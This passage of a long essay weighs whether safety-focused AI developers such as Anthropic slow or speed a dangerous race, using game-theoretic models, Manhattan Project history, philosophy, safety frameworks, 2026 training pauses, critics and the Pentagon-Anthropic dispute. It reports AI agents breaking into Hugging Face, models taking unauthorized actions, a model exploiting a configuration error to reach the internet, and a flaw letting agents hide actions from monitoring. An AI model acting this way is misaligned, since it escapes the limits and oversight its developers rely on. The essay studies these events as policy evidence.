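| It enters, with no effect on the race | 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 20% | 15% |
| It enters, and the faster race adds 4 points | 15% + 4% | 19% |
| The same, but its influence cuts the careless developer's risk to 16% | 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 16% + 4% | 17% |

Entering reduces the risk by 3 points (0.3 × 10) if it has no other effect. If it also intensifies the race and this adds 4 points, entering raises the risk by 1 point overall. A moderate influence on rivals would bring the total back to a 1-point reduction. Nobody has measured these numbers, and small changes in them can change whether entering raises or lowers the risk.

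The result also depends on how hard it is to make AI safe. Anthropic's *Core Views* considers three possibilities, ranging from easy to close to impossible. If safety is easy, even careless developers will probably avoid disaster, so it matters little who leads. If it is close to impossible, careful developers will fail too. For example, if the risk were 88 percent with a careful leader and 90 percent with a careless one, the same 30-point shift would reduce the overall risk by only 0.6 points, which a slightly faster race could easily outweigh.

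A careful leader makes the most difference if safety is difficult but achievable, and Anthropic designed its research mainly for that case. It wrote that in the worst case its role would be to gather evidence of the danger and help stop AI development. It also warned that the signs might be sudden and hard to spot. A company could therefore keep racing for some time without realizing that, by its own reasoning, it should stop.

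The test also has a problem when several companies apply it, because each may consider itself the careful one and expect to raise the chance of a good outcome by 30 points. Only one can lead, so they can't all be right, but each adds to the race.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) offers a way to estimate how much danger a new competitor might add. The paper came out of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute before most of today's AI companies existed. In its model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *m* and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins.

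The winner's AI works properly with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures *enmity*. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. The model then looks for a *Nash equilibrium*, a situation in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *d*, two things happen:

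- Its chance of winning rises by *d*/*m*. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth *s* × *e* to the team, so it gains *dse*/*m*.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case the risk of disaster is now higher by *d*. This costs it *d*/*n*.

The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, which gives

*s* = *m*/(*ne*)

or complete safety if the result is greater than 1. With *m* = 1 and *e* = 0.8, two teams choose a safety level of 1/(2 × 0.8), or about 0.63. A third team lowers this to 1/(3 × 0.8), or about 0.42, and the chance of disaster rises from about 38 to 58 percent.

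Lower enmity could offset the effect of the third team. Safety depends on *n* × *e*, so when two teams become three, enmity must fall by a third, from 0.8 to about 0.53, to keep risk the same. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reduce enmity by sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims or merging. Enmity in the model is about a rival's *successful* AI, so better precautions alone would not reduce it. Teams would need some assurance that they would share in the benefits if a rival won.

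The argument for having democracies build advanced AI first raises enmity, *e*, which is 1 for someone who thinks a Chinese success would be as bad as a disaster. If two teams both think this way about each other, safety falls from 0.63 to 0.5.

Knowing more about the competition can also make the race more dangerous. The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster when *m* = 1 and *e* = 0.8:

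| What each team knows | Two teams | Three teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 38% | 58% |
| Only its own capability | 63% | 71% |
| Everyone's capability | 59% | 69% |

AI companies are probably closest to the last row because they publish test results for the models they release, although they know less about one another's unreleased models. In that row, the second-place team can overtake the leader only by being less safe by the size of the gap between them, which is too risky when the gap is wide. The leader can therefore choose a safety level equal to its lead divided by *e*. With *e* = 0.8, a lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of only 0.25, while a lead of 0.8 allows complete safety.

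This gives some support to Amodei's idea of a buffer that lets democracies be more cautious. It also shows why even a careful new competitor is a risk, because the leader has less room for precautions if the newcomer finishes just behind it.

The teams in this model all have the same preferences, so the model can't directly show what a more responsible team would do. But its scoring rule suggests that a careful team will do little to make the outcome safer unless it is also much more capable or changes how its rival behaves. Suppose there are two teams, with *m* = 1, and one insists on a safety level of 0.9 while the other settles for 0.4. The careful team wins only if its capability exceeds its rival's by more than 0.5, which happens one time in eight.

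Defenders of Anthropic could reject the model's assumption that precautions always slow a developer down. Amodei says the company set out to show that it could build carefully and still succeed commercially. Some safety methods do improve products. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, trains an AI system on people's ratings of its answers, which makes it both better behaved and more useful to customers. However, a safety method that helps to sell AI may also attract more money and competitors, so it could reduce one danger while adding to another. The model also leaves out laws that could bind every team.

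### The fear of a German bomb

The scientists who started the American and British atomic bomb projects believed that if they did not build the bomb, Nazi Germany would. Several of those who raised the alarm were refugees of Jewish descent, including Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard in the United States and Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls in Britain.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who worked on the bomb in Britain and then at Los Alamos, had a similar motive. In *Leaving the Manhatten Project*, the blogger Bruce Miller (2005) quotes Rotblat's explanation that he had convinced himself the Allies could stop Germany from using a bomb only if they had one too and threatened to retaliate. He never meant the Allies to use it, even against Germany.

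The fear of a German bomb was reasonable at first. *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* (Wellerstein, 2015) describes how the physicist Arthur Compton warned in June 1942 that Germany might drop atomic bombs in 1943. Compton had no intelligence about the German programme. He assumed that German scientists knew as much as American ones, and he was largely right. But at about the time the Americans moved from research to production, the Germans decided that a bomb would take too much effort and stopped treating it as a priority. They continued small-scale reactor research.

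The Allies learned this gradually. By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was making no significant progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he could not accept this conclusion while any real doubt remained. In June the American secretary of war spoke to members of Congress about the race with Germany in the past tense. In November the scientific head of an Allied mission searching captured laboratories decided that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one soon.

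The Allies had started building the bomb to deter Germany, but by then they were preparing to use it against Japan, which had no atomic weapons. Rotblat also recalls in *Rotblat Account* that Groves said over dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union.

Rotblat had doubts well before he left. In an interview transcript from the National Security Archive, he said he stayed because the Germans might still find a shortcut. He resigned when he learned in late 1944 that they had given up, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. He is the only scientist known to have left the project for moral reasons, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*.

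Many of Rotblat's colleagues had also joined because of the German threat. He says the most common reason they gave for staying was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some expected it to save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the work should stop but feared for their careers. In his view, most scientists were content to let other people decide how to use their work.

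Rotblat's account is one man's recollection, published forty years later, and his motives for leaving may have been mixed. Wellerstein notes that a biographer has discussed other reasons. Security officers forbade Rotblat to discuss his real reason, and the official explanation was that he was worried about his wife in Poland. But Wellerstein's documents independently show that the project continued as its original justification weakened.

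The comparison with AI is limited because Germany was barely competing by 1944, whereas several AI companies openly compete to build the most capable models. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, its rivals would continue. The bomb project is therefore poor evidence that AI developers are imagining their competition, though they could still exaggerate how close a rival is or how recklessly it would behave. As Groves's reply shows, such a fear is hard to disprove when the imagined outcome is terrible enough.

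The history is more useful for judging promises to stop. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. The scientists at Los Alamos had a clearer test, which was whether Germany had a bomb programme, and almost all of them kept working after it became clear that Germany did not. Employees of an AI company will have similar reasons to stay and will rarely get such a clear answer.

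The bomb project also helped start another race. Stalin began a crash programme within weeks of Hiroshima, and spies at Los Alamos had already given Soviet scientists valuable information. The Soviet Union would probably have built a bomb eventually, but the American project made the work more urgent and easier. A careful AI developer can have the same effect if rivals copy its discoveries or steal its models.

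### Is "someone else will do it" a good excuse?

Philosophers discussed this excuse long before AI companies used it. Glover (1975), in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, considers a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody did the work but says, correctly, that someone else will take the job otherwise. Glover observes that a hired killer or a death camp guard could say the same. Most people would reject the excuse from them, but it is hard to explain why if only the consequences of an act matter.

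A common answer to the excuse that somebody else would do the work anyway is to ask what would happen if everybody did the same, but Glover finds this unsatisfactory. If "everybody" means every scientist whose refusal would merely pass the job to somebody equally qualified, then general refusal changes nothing and the excuse survives. If the question leaves out how others will behave, following the answer can be disastrous. A country might disarm because the world would be better if every country did, and then be destroyed because it was the only one that disarmed. Amodei has much the same worry about an AI pause that only democracies observe.

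Glover prefers to look at side effects. The scientist who refuses the weapons job could do something more useful, which whoever takes the job instead might never have done. Refusing on principle may also influence colleagues. In a line that the writer Pablo Stafforini quotes, Glover says that such acts reduce social pressure on others. This might have mattered at Los Alamos, where some scientists thought the project should stop but didn't want to take a stand alone. Someone who takes the job can still campaign against such work but will look like a hypocrite. A scientist might also take the job planning to do just enough work to avoid being fired. That would mean constantly deceiving the employer, and Glover warns that the dishonesty could spread to the rest of the scientist's life.

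Another of Glover's arguments concerns harms too small to notice. A hundred bandits each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. The next week, feeling guilty, each bandit instead takes a single bean from every bowl. No bandit now does any villager noticeable harm, but the villagers are just as hungry. He concludes that each bandit is responsible for a share of the total harm. By the same reasoning, a company that brings dangerous AI forward by only two weeks is still responsible for those two weeks, especially if ten other companies do the same.

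Glover doesn't claim that side effects always count against taking the job. A scientist with little influence, a large family and no other prospects might be justified in accepting it. Defenders of Anthropic have a better reply, because they claim both that someone else would build advanced AI and that the company builds it differently. A developer that takes more precautions than its rivals could change the outcome, unlike a weapons scientist who replaces an equally good one. If Anthropic's founders had stayed out, they would also have lost the chance to study leading models inside their own company and to compete with other developers for staff.

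This reply is sound up to a point, but a company that makes it can no longer use the simplest version of the excuse. If the company claims to make a difference, it has to count all the differences it makes, including the rivals it encourages and the time it takes away from everyone else. Every developer can also call itself the careful one, so the claim needs evidence from outside the company.

Glover pays particular attention to side effects that feed on themselves, which he calls spirals. When people sell a currency, confidence in it falls, so more people sell. A small political party hopes for an upward spiral, in which each vote persuades other people that it can win. Amodei's race to the top would also be an upward spiral, in which each company's precautions lead others to add their own. A new competitor could just as well start a downward spiral, and what its rivals did next would show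 which kind it had started.

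## Have safety-minded AI companies changed how others behave?

AI companies have adopted many of the same safety practices since 2023, and Anthropic was often early. This fits Amodei's idea of a "race to the top", in which one company's precautions push others to match them. It also fits the simpler explanation that all the companies were responding to the same governments, public worries and alarming test results.

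### How safety frameworks spread

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Anthropic published the first from a major AI company, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy set out increasingly strict safety levels, modelled on the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. If tests suggested that a model could seriously help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic had to add stronger protections against misuse and theft. If it couldn't do so in time, it promised to pause training.

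About five weeks later, OpenAI announced that it was writing a similar policy. It published this policy, the Preparedness Framework, that December, according to its progress report on its voluntary commitments (OpenAI, 2025). Google DeepMind published its own in May 2024.

The sequence suggests imitation, but governments were also pressing for such policies. In July 2023 seven companies, including these three, promised the White House that they would test their models for serious dangers. Britain then asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its summit at Bletchley Park in early November, and OpenAI made its announcement a week before the summit. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had also been promoting such policies and had advised Anthropic. OpenAI would probably have published something that autumn anyway, so Anthropic's example more likely affected what the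 policy contained.

Government pressure is easier to see in the next step. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they had set. Google DeepMind published its framework four days before the Seoul meeting. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published theirs in the first half of February 2025, as the deadline arrived. If these four had only been following Anthropic's example, they would have had no reason to publish at the same time.

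But the Seoul promises closely resembled Anthropic's policy of tests, thresholds and conditions for stopping. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists features that many companies' frameworks share, including conditions for halting development, a timetable for testing and some form of internal and external oversight. Anthropic and METR probably supplied much of the template, and governments probably persuaded other companies to use it.

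California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed the bill only days before the legislature passed it, so the endorsement probably made little difference. Its earlier example may have mattered more, because legislators could ask companies to do what several already did. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate governance framework to explain how its practices fit the California law and the European Union's code for general-purpose AI.

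SB 53 lets companies choose their own danger thresholds. A company can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the change and gives a justification. The law therefore does more to keep companies publishing their frameworks than to preserve what those frameworks contain.

Companies may also act alike because their models reach the same abilities at about the same time. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons. OpenAI took a similar step in July with a new version of ChatGPT that could act as an agent. OpenAI had warned in February that its models were getting close to having this ability, so it was preparing before Anthropic acted.

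### When rivals become a reason to loosen the rules

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses two main capability thresholds. OpenAI may not deploy a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the risk, and a model that reaches "Critical" also needs safeguards during development.

The same version allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The reasoning is that withholding a dangerous capability protects the public much less once anyone can get it elsewhere. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, then announce the adjustment publicly, and would keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. But OpenAI itself judges whether it has met these conditions. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leaders can reject them, and a board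 committee oversees the process.

This clause works in the opposite direction to a race to the top, because it lets a more careful company lower its standard when a rival is careless. It permits OpenAI to weaken safeguards but is not evidence that OpenAI has done so.

In response to the 2018 staff protests over Project Maven, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It dropped both promises in February 2025. Two of its senior executives said that there was a global competition for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead it, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on national security. Google's pledge did not become an industry norm, and OpenAI had removed its own blanket ban on military uses a year before Google's change.

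Anthropic followed in February 2026 with the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company weakened its promise to halt work on new models if their abilities outran its safety measures. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. It promised instead to publish safety goals and regular risk reports. It also separated the steps it would take alone from stricter ones it thought the whole industry should adopt.

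Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, said Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used in its marketing. Khlaaf argued that Anthropic had focused on possible catastrophes since its first policy and paid too little attention to harm from existing systems, such as ordinary chatbot errors.

All three companies gave a version of the same reason, that restraint achieves little if rivals don't share it. This may be true for each company, but it makes every company's promise depend on what the others do. It also counts against the idea of a race to the top, because Anthropic had kept its original promise for more than two years and, by its own account, its rivals' behaviour still made it unwise for one company to pause alone.

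### The pauses of 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or temporarily pause AI development. That same week, OpenAI argued instead that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately decide the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Over the next six months both companies slowed down on their own.

| When | Company | What it stopped or delayed | Main reason it gave |
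|---|---|---|---|
| Summer, announced 18 August | OpenAI | One kind of training on its newest models for two weeks; its largest planned run for longer | A break-in by its own AI agents, and a new model's skill at cyberattacks |
| Summer, reported 1 September | Anthropic | Training in some environments, and work on new product features | Unauthorised actions by its models |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model gained limited internet access |
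| November to January | Anthropic | The main training run of its next model, for at least six weeks | A higher standard for security and alignment |

The first pause is the best evidence that safety frameworks can affect expensive decisions. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the pause to the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and to preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which it estimates takes about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it checks. If Anthropic's 2023 policy influenced OpenAI's framework, that policy may have contributed to the pause three years later, though the break-in alone might have been enough to cause it.

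OpenAI, rather than Anthropic, took the lead that August. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that all the leading companies had adopted the word "pacing" and signed an open letter called Pacing the Frontier. Anthropic said at the time that it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

Two weeks later Anthropic disclosed that it had slowed parts of its work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams. It also called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing".

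Some people in the industry thought the letter had caused both companies to pause, according to Fortune (2026). One of them, a commentator widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, called it a possible success story but added that next time the companies should act before losing control of anything. But, as the remark suggests, both companies had just had serious incidents and would have had reason to slow down without a letter.

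The events around Amodei's September essay are just as hard to untangle. Parekh (2026) writes in *‘All Together Now’ in AI* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei's call for slower progress on Saturday 12 September, the day the essay appeared. Two days earlier, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had publicly opposed slowing down.

OpenAI was already moving towards a slowdown, so the quick agreement may not be a sign of influence. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported on 8 September that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hoped the industry would slow down. By 11 September its chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). Siddiqui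 also reports that OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new customers for its $200 subscription. That shortage gave it a commercial reason to use fewer chips for training.

Agreeing in public also required little of the chief executives. OpenAI paused again eight days after the essay, but because of another incident. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) explains that a research model had used a configuration error to reach the internet. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the containment, monitoring and incident reporting the company now uses.

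OpenAI's public position has moved closer to Anthropic's since June. In a later policy statement, OpenAI promised to work with other leading developers on voluntary standards "with or without government support", and to seek international agreement on when development should slow or stop. Anthropic may have influenced this change, but OpenAI may also have been responding to three months of trouble with its own agents.

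### How much time did Anthropic's delay buy?

Anthropic's delay in November is different because no incident prompted it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company wanted better security for its model weights and better alignment before it trained the next generation. He calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

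One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked how anyone could know the pause was real, since Anthropic might have just finished the first stage of training another model and planned to use its chips for later stages anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose the company if the announcement were a cover. The risk of exposure offers some protection, but outsiders have no direct way to check.

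The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay of a training run would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), who reports the estimate in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks the group's forecasting model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is small because Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods during the delay, and the next model will benefit when training starts.

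Amodei's description and Lifland's estimate can both be right. Six weeks is a lot for a company to lose when its rivals are close behind, so the delay is fairly good evidence that Anthropic will make sacrifices. But the delay gives the rest of the world very little extra time.

Another of Anthropic's measures would have a larger effect if it lasted. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using each new leading model to improve AI capabilities. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept to this wait while AI was rapidly improving itself, the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Using the AI Futures Project's model, Gould and Bostock (2026) found in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days.

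The total delay can be longer than a single wait because the rule applies to each new model, and each model helps to build the next. The delay is still modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would lead to a total delay of about four months, whereas Amodei had hoped in September that slowing down would gain an extra year or two.

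It is too early to know whether rivals will copy either measure, because Anthropic made its announcement only on 30 November. An unprompted delay by another company would be much better evidence of influence than a statement of support.

### The critics' case

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety organised a statement against it. The signatories of *The MisAnthropic Statement* write that the company warns about AI that improves itself "yet races to build it first". They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". According to Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, the Center made three charges:

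- Anthropic warns the public about self-improving AI but presents it to investors as an advantage.
- It weakened its safety policy in February.
- It lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

The signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to develop AI as fast as possible. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports more than a thousand signatories. It also reports that the share sale raised over $81 billion and valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, which helps explain why critics care so much about the company's safety reputation.

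The breadth of the coalition shows that distrust of Anthropic is widespread, but it is weak evidence of whether the company has changed its rivals. Some signatories think Anthropic is moving too fast, while others want the whole industry to move faster. The statement also does not claim that other developers are safer. It says Anthropic's rivals are racing too, and singles out Anthropic because only Anthropic presents itself as an AI safety company.

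The February policy change supports the second charge. The evidence on the lobbying charge is more mixed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, examined a leaked draft of the company's federal bill and found it stronger than an existing proposal in some ways and weaker in others. He was not sure it was better than no bill at all, because it would have overridden so much state law. By the end of November, Amodei was arguing that federal rules should be a minimum and that states should be free to go further in most areas. This answers part of the criticism, although Anthropic's lobbying on an actual bill will be better evidence than an essay.

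Amodei defends Anthropic's record by pointing out that it has several times given up revenue or part of its lead. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post argued that it would be a bad bet for Anthropic to stop alone if AI has an 80 percent chance of going well when Anthropic leads and 60 percent when anyone else does. As with the founders' own test, whether stopping is a bad bet also depends on how much Anthropic speeds up the race.

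Critics in online forums argue that the people who scaled up OpenAI's early language models and then founded Anthropic sped up AI so much that no later safety work could compensate. In the spring of 2022, however, Anthropic had a version of Claude and chose to study it rather than release it. The commercial rush began anyway when OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Anthropic has since released some of the best models in the world, which has probably pushed its rivals to work faster, though nobody has measured by how much.

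Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that Anthropic's good practices can spread but argues that its speed spreads too. He thinks this is a bad trade if its best practices are still inadequate.

Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and also signed the November statement, sets a different standard in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). He is unsure whether it is moral to build a dangerous technology because one can do it more safely than a competitor, but he argues that anyone who does so has an even greater duty to change the circumstances that make it necessary. He criticises Amodei for changing the subject when an interviewer asked in September whether AI could kill everyone. By this standard, Anthropic's calls for laws and a coordinated slowdown count in its favour, but reassuring answers about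 the danger make those laws harder to pass.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Fortune (2026) reports that he thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake. He wrote that Anthropic's staff had grasped this but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

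If Coxon describes the company's thinking correctly, that thinking conflicts with the race to the top. The more Anthropic makes its rivals careful, the less it matters whether Anthropic wins. If Anthropic still needs to win because nobody else is careful enough, its influence on them has so far been limited.

### How to tell influence from coincidence

The most useful evidence would be a practice that rivals were unlikely to adopt for any other reason. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that Anthropic influences its rivals and that it doesn't. A rival then adopts one of its practices. If the chance of this was *a* with influence and *b* without it, the new probability of influence is

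*a* ÷ (*a* + *b*)

The spread of safety frameworks is weaker evidence of influence than it looks, because governments asked for them and they were likely to spread anyway. Suppose a rival had a 95 percent chance of publishing one if it was influenced and an 80 percent chance if it wasn't. Seeing it publish one would raise the probability of influence from 50 percent to only 54 percent. A 14-day wait before using a new model for research would be stronger evidence, because it delays work and is unusual. If the chances of a rival adopting it were 40 percent with influence and 5 percent without, adoption would raise the probability from 50 percent to 89 percent, and not adopting it would lower the probability to about 39 percent. These numbers are invented for illustration.

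Amodei's claim that rivals respond to what recruits tell them is also testable. Companies could publish the anonymized reasons candidates gave for turning them down, and the dates of their own policy changes. If recruiting drives these changes, companies that compete with Anthropic for staff should adopt its practices sooner than those that do not. Mowshowitz notes that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise its safety practices whether or not they care about them. Their stated reasons would then be a poor guide to what they want, although rivals might still act on them.

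The use of outside evaluators could be another test of Anthropic's influence. Anthropic promised in September to give evaluators nearly the same access as its employees, and Amodei says they have since begun work. The White House has encouraged other companies to take similar steps, so if they do, it will be unclear whether Anthropic influenced them. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, also reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot earlier in 2026, possibly before Anthropic made its promise. Reuters reports that the two groups found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. Researchers would need OpenAI's internal discussions from that time to find out why it allowed the review.

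A rival's unprompted decision to delay training or adopt a waiting period would be easier to interpret. But Amodei wants Congress to require waiting periods and outside evaluators, and if it does, nobody will be able to tell which companies would have followed Anthropic voluntarily.

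## Who decides which AI developers are trusted?

After the Second World War, Congress had to decide who would control atomic energy in the United States. The Army had just built the bomb, so it could claim more experience than anyone else. It helped draft the May-Johnson bill, which Congress eventually rejected because it gave the military too much power, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. Some leading scientists, including Fermi and Oppenheimer, thought the bill acceptable, but many of their colleagues in Chicago and Oak Ridge disagreed. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* explains that these colleagues had tolerated military control in wartime but wanted to exchange ideas freely again. They particularly disliked the penalties of ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine for security violations.

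President Truman withdrew his support, and in December 1945 Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill that put civilians in charge. According to Atomic Archive, General Groves objected to the bill's weak security, the small role it gave the military and civilian custody of the bombs. The House wanted to reserve one seat on the new commission for the armed forces but, Time reported, backed down when the Senate insisted on five civilians. The military got a liaison committee instead. The Nuclear Museum says Groves persuaded Senator Arthur Vandenberg to propose it.

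McMahon's supporters objected to soldiers having the final say over atomic energy in peacetime, however competent they were. The new Atomic Energy Commission still kept secrets and made bombs, but Congress had chosen who would be in charge, after months of public argument. Congress has passed no comparable law for AI, and in 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fought over a similar question through contract terms, social media posts and lawsuits.

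### How the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out

In July 2025 the Pentagon hired Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI agents for "key national security missions" (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents that the news site sued to obtain. All four companies agreed to advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy, join simulated exercises and forecast the dangers of their own future models. In return they could receive briefings on military missions and threats.

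Anthropic already had a close relationship with the military. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California records that defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and that the Pentagon gave the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

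Anthropic couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing these limits, so it had to trust the Pentagon to keep to the contract.

In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract.

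Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier whose products could endanger national security systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the government would not treat Claude as essential if it thought the model was too dangerous to use.

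Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The formal notice reached Anthropic on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had written the assessment calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat, told Amodei in an email about a new contract that they were "very close".

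### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had applied the label under two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked one label in March, as CBS News' *Judge blocks Pentagon from labeling Anthropic AI a "supply chain risk"* reported. She gave her final ruling on 27 August, and a federal appeals court in Washington ruled on the other label on 25 September.

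| | Judge Lin, San Francisco | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 law on military systems | A 2018 law on federal purchasing |
| What counts as a risk | Sabotage or subversion by an adversary | Manipulation by anyone, whatever the motive |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Result | Struck down the label, Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors | Upheld the label, by two votes to one |

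Lin found no evidence that Anthropic could change or shut down a model once the military had installed it. The government stopped relying on that claim during the case and argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. But the Pentagon tests each new version before using it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than other AI models. The government's only remaining argument specific to Anthropic was that it "cannot trust Anthropic to ensure the integrity of its models". Lin concluded that the government had lost this trust mainly because Anthropic criticised it in public.

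The appeals court gave the Pentagon much more latitude. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the military can't keep using old versions forever. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. The majority assumed that Anthropic meant well but held that its intentions didn't matter under the 2018 law.

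Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the law as covering deception and subversion rather than a supplier that openly enforces limits the government dislikes. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. On the majority's reading, a company could be labeled a security risk for saying openly what it won't do, which would discourage the openness that helps outsiders judge a developer.

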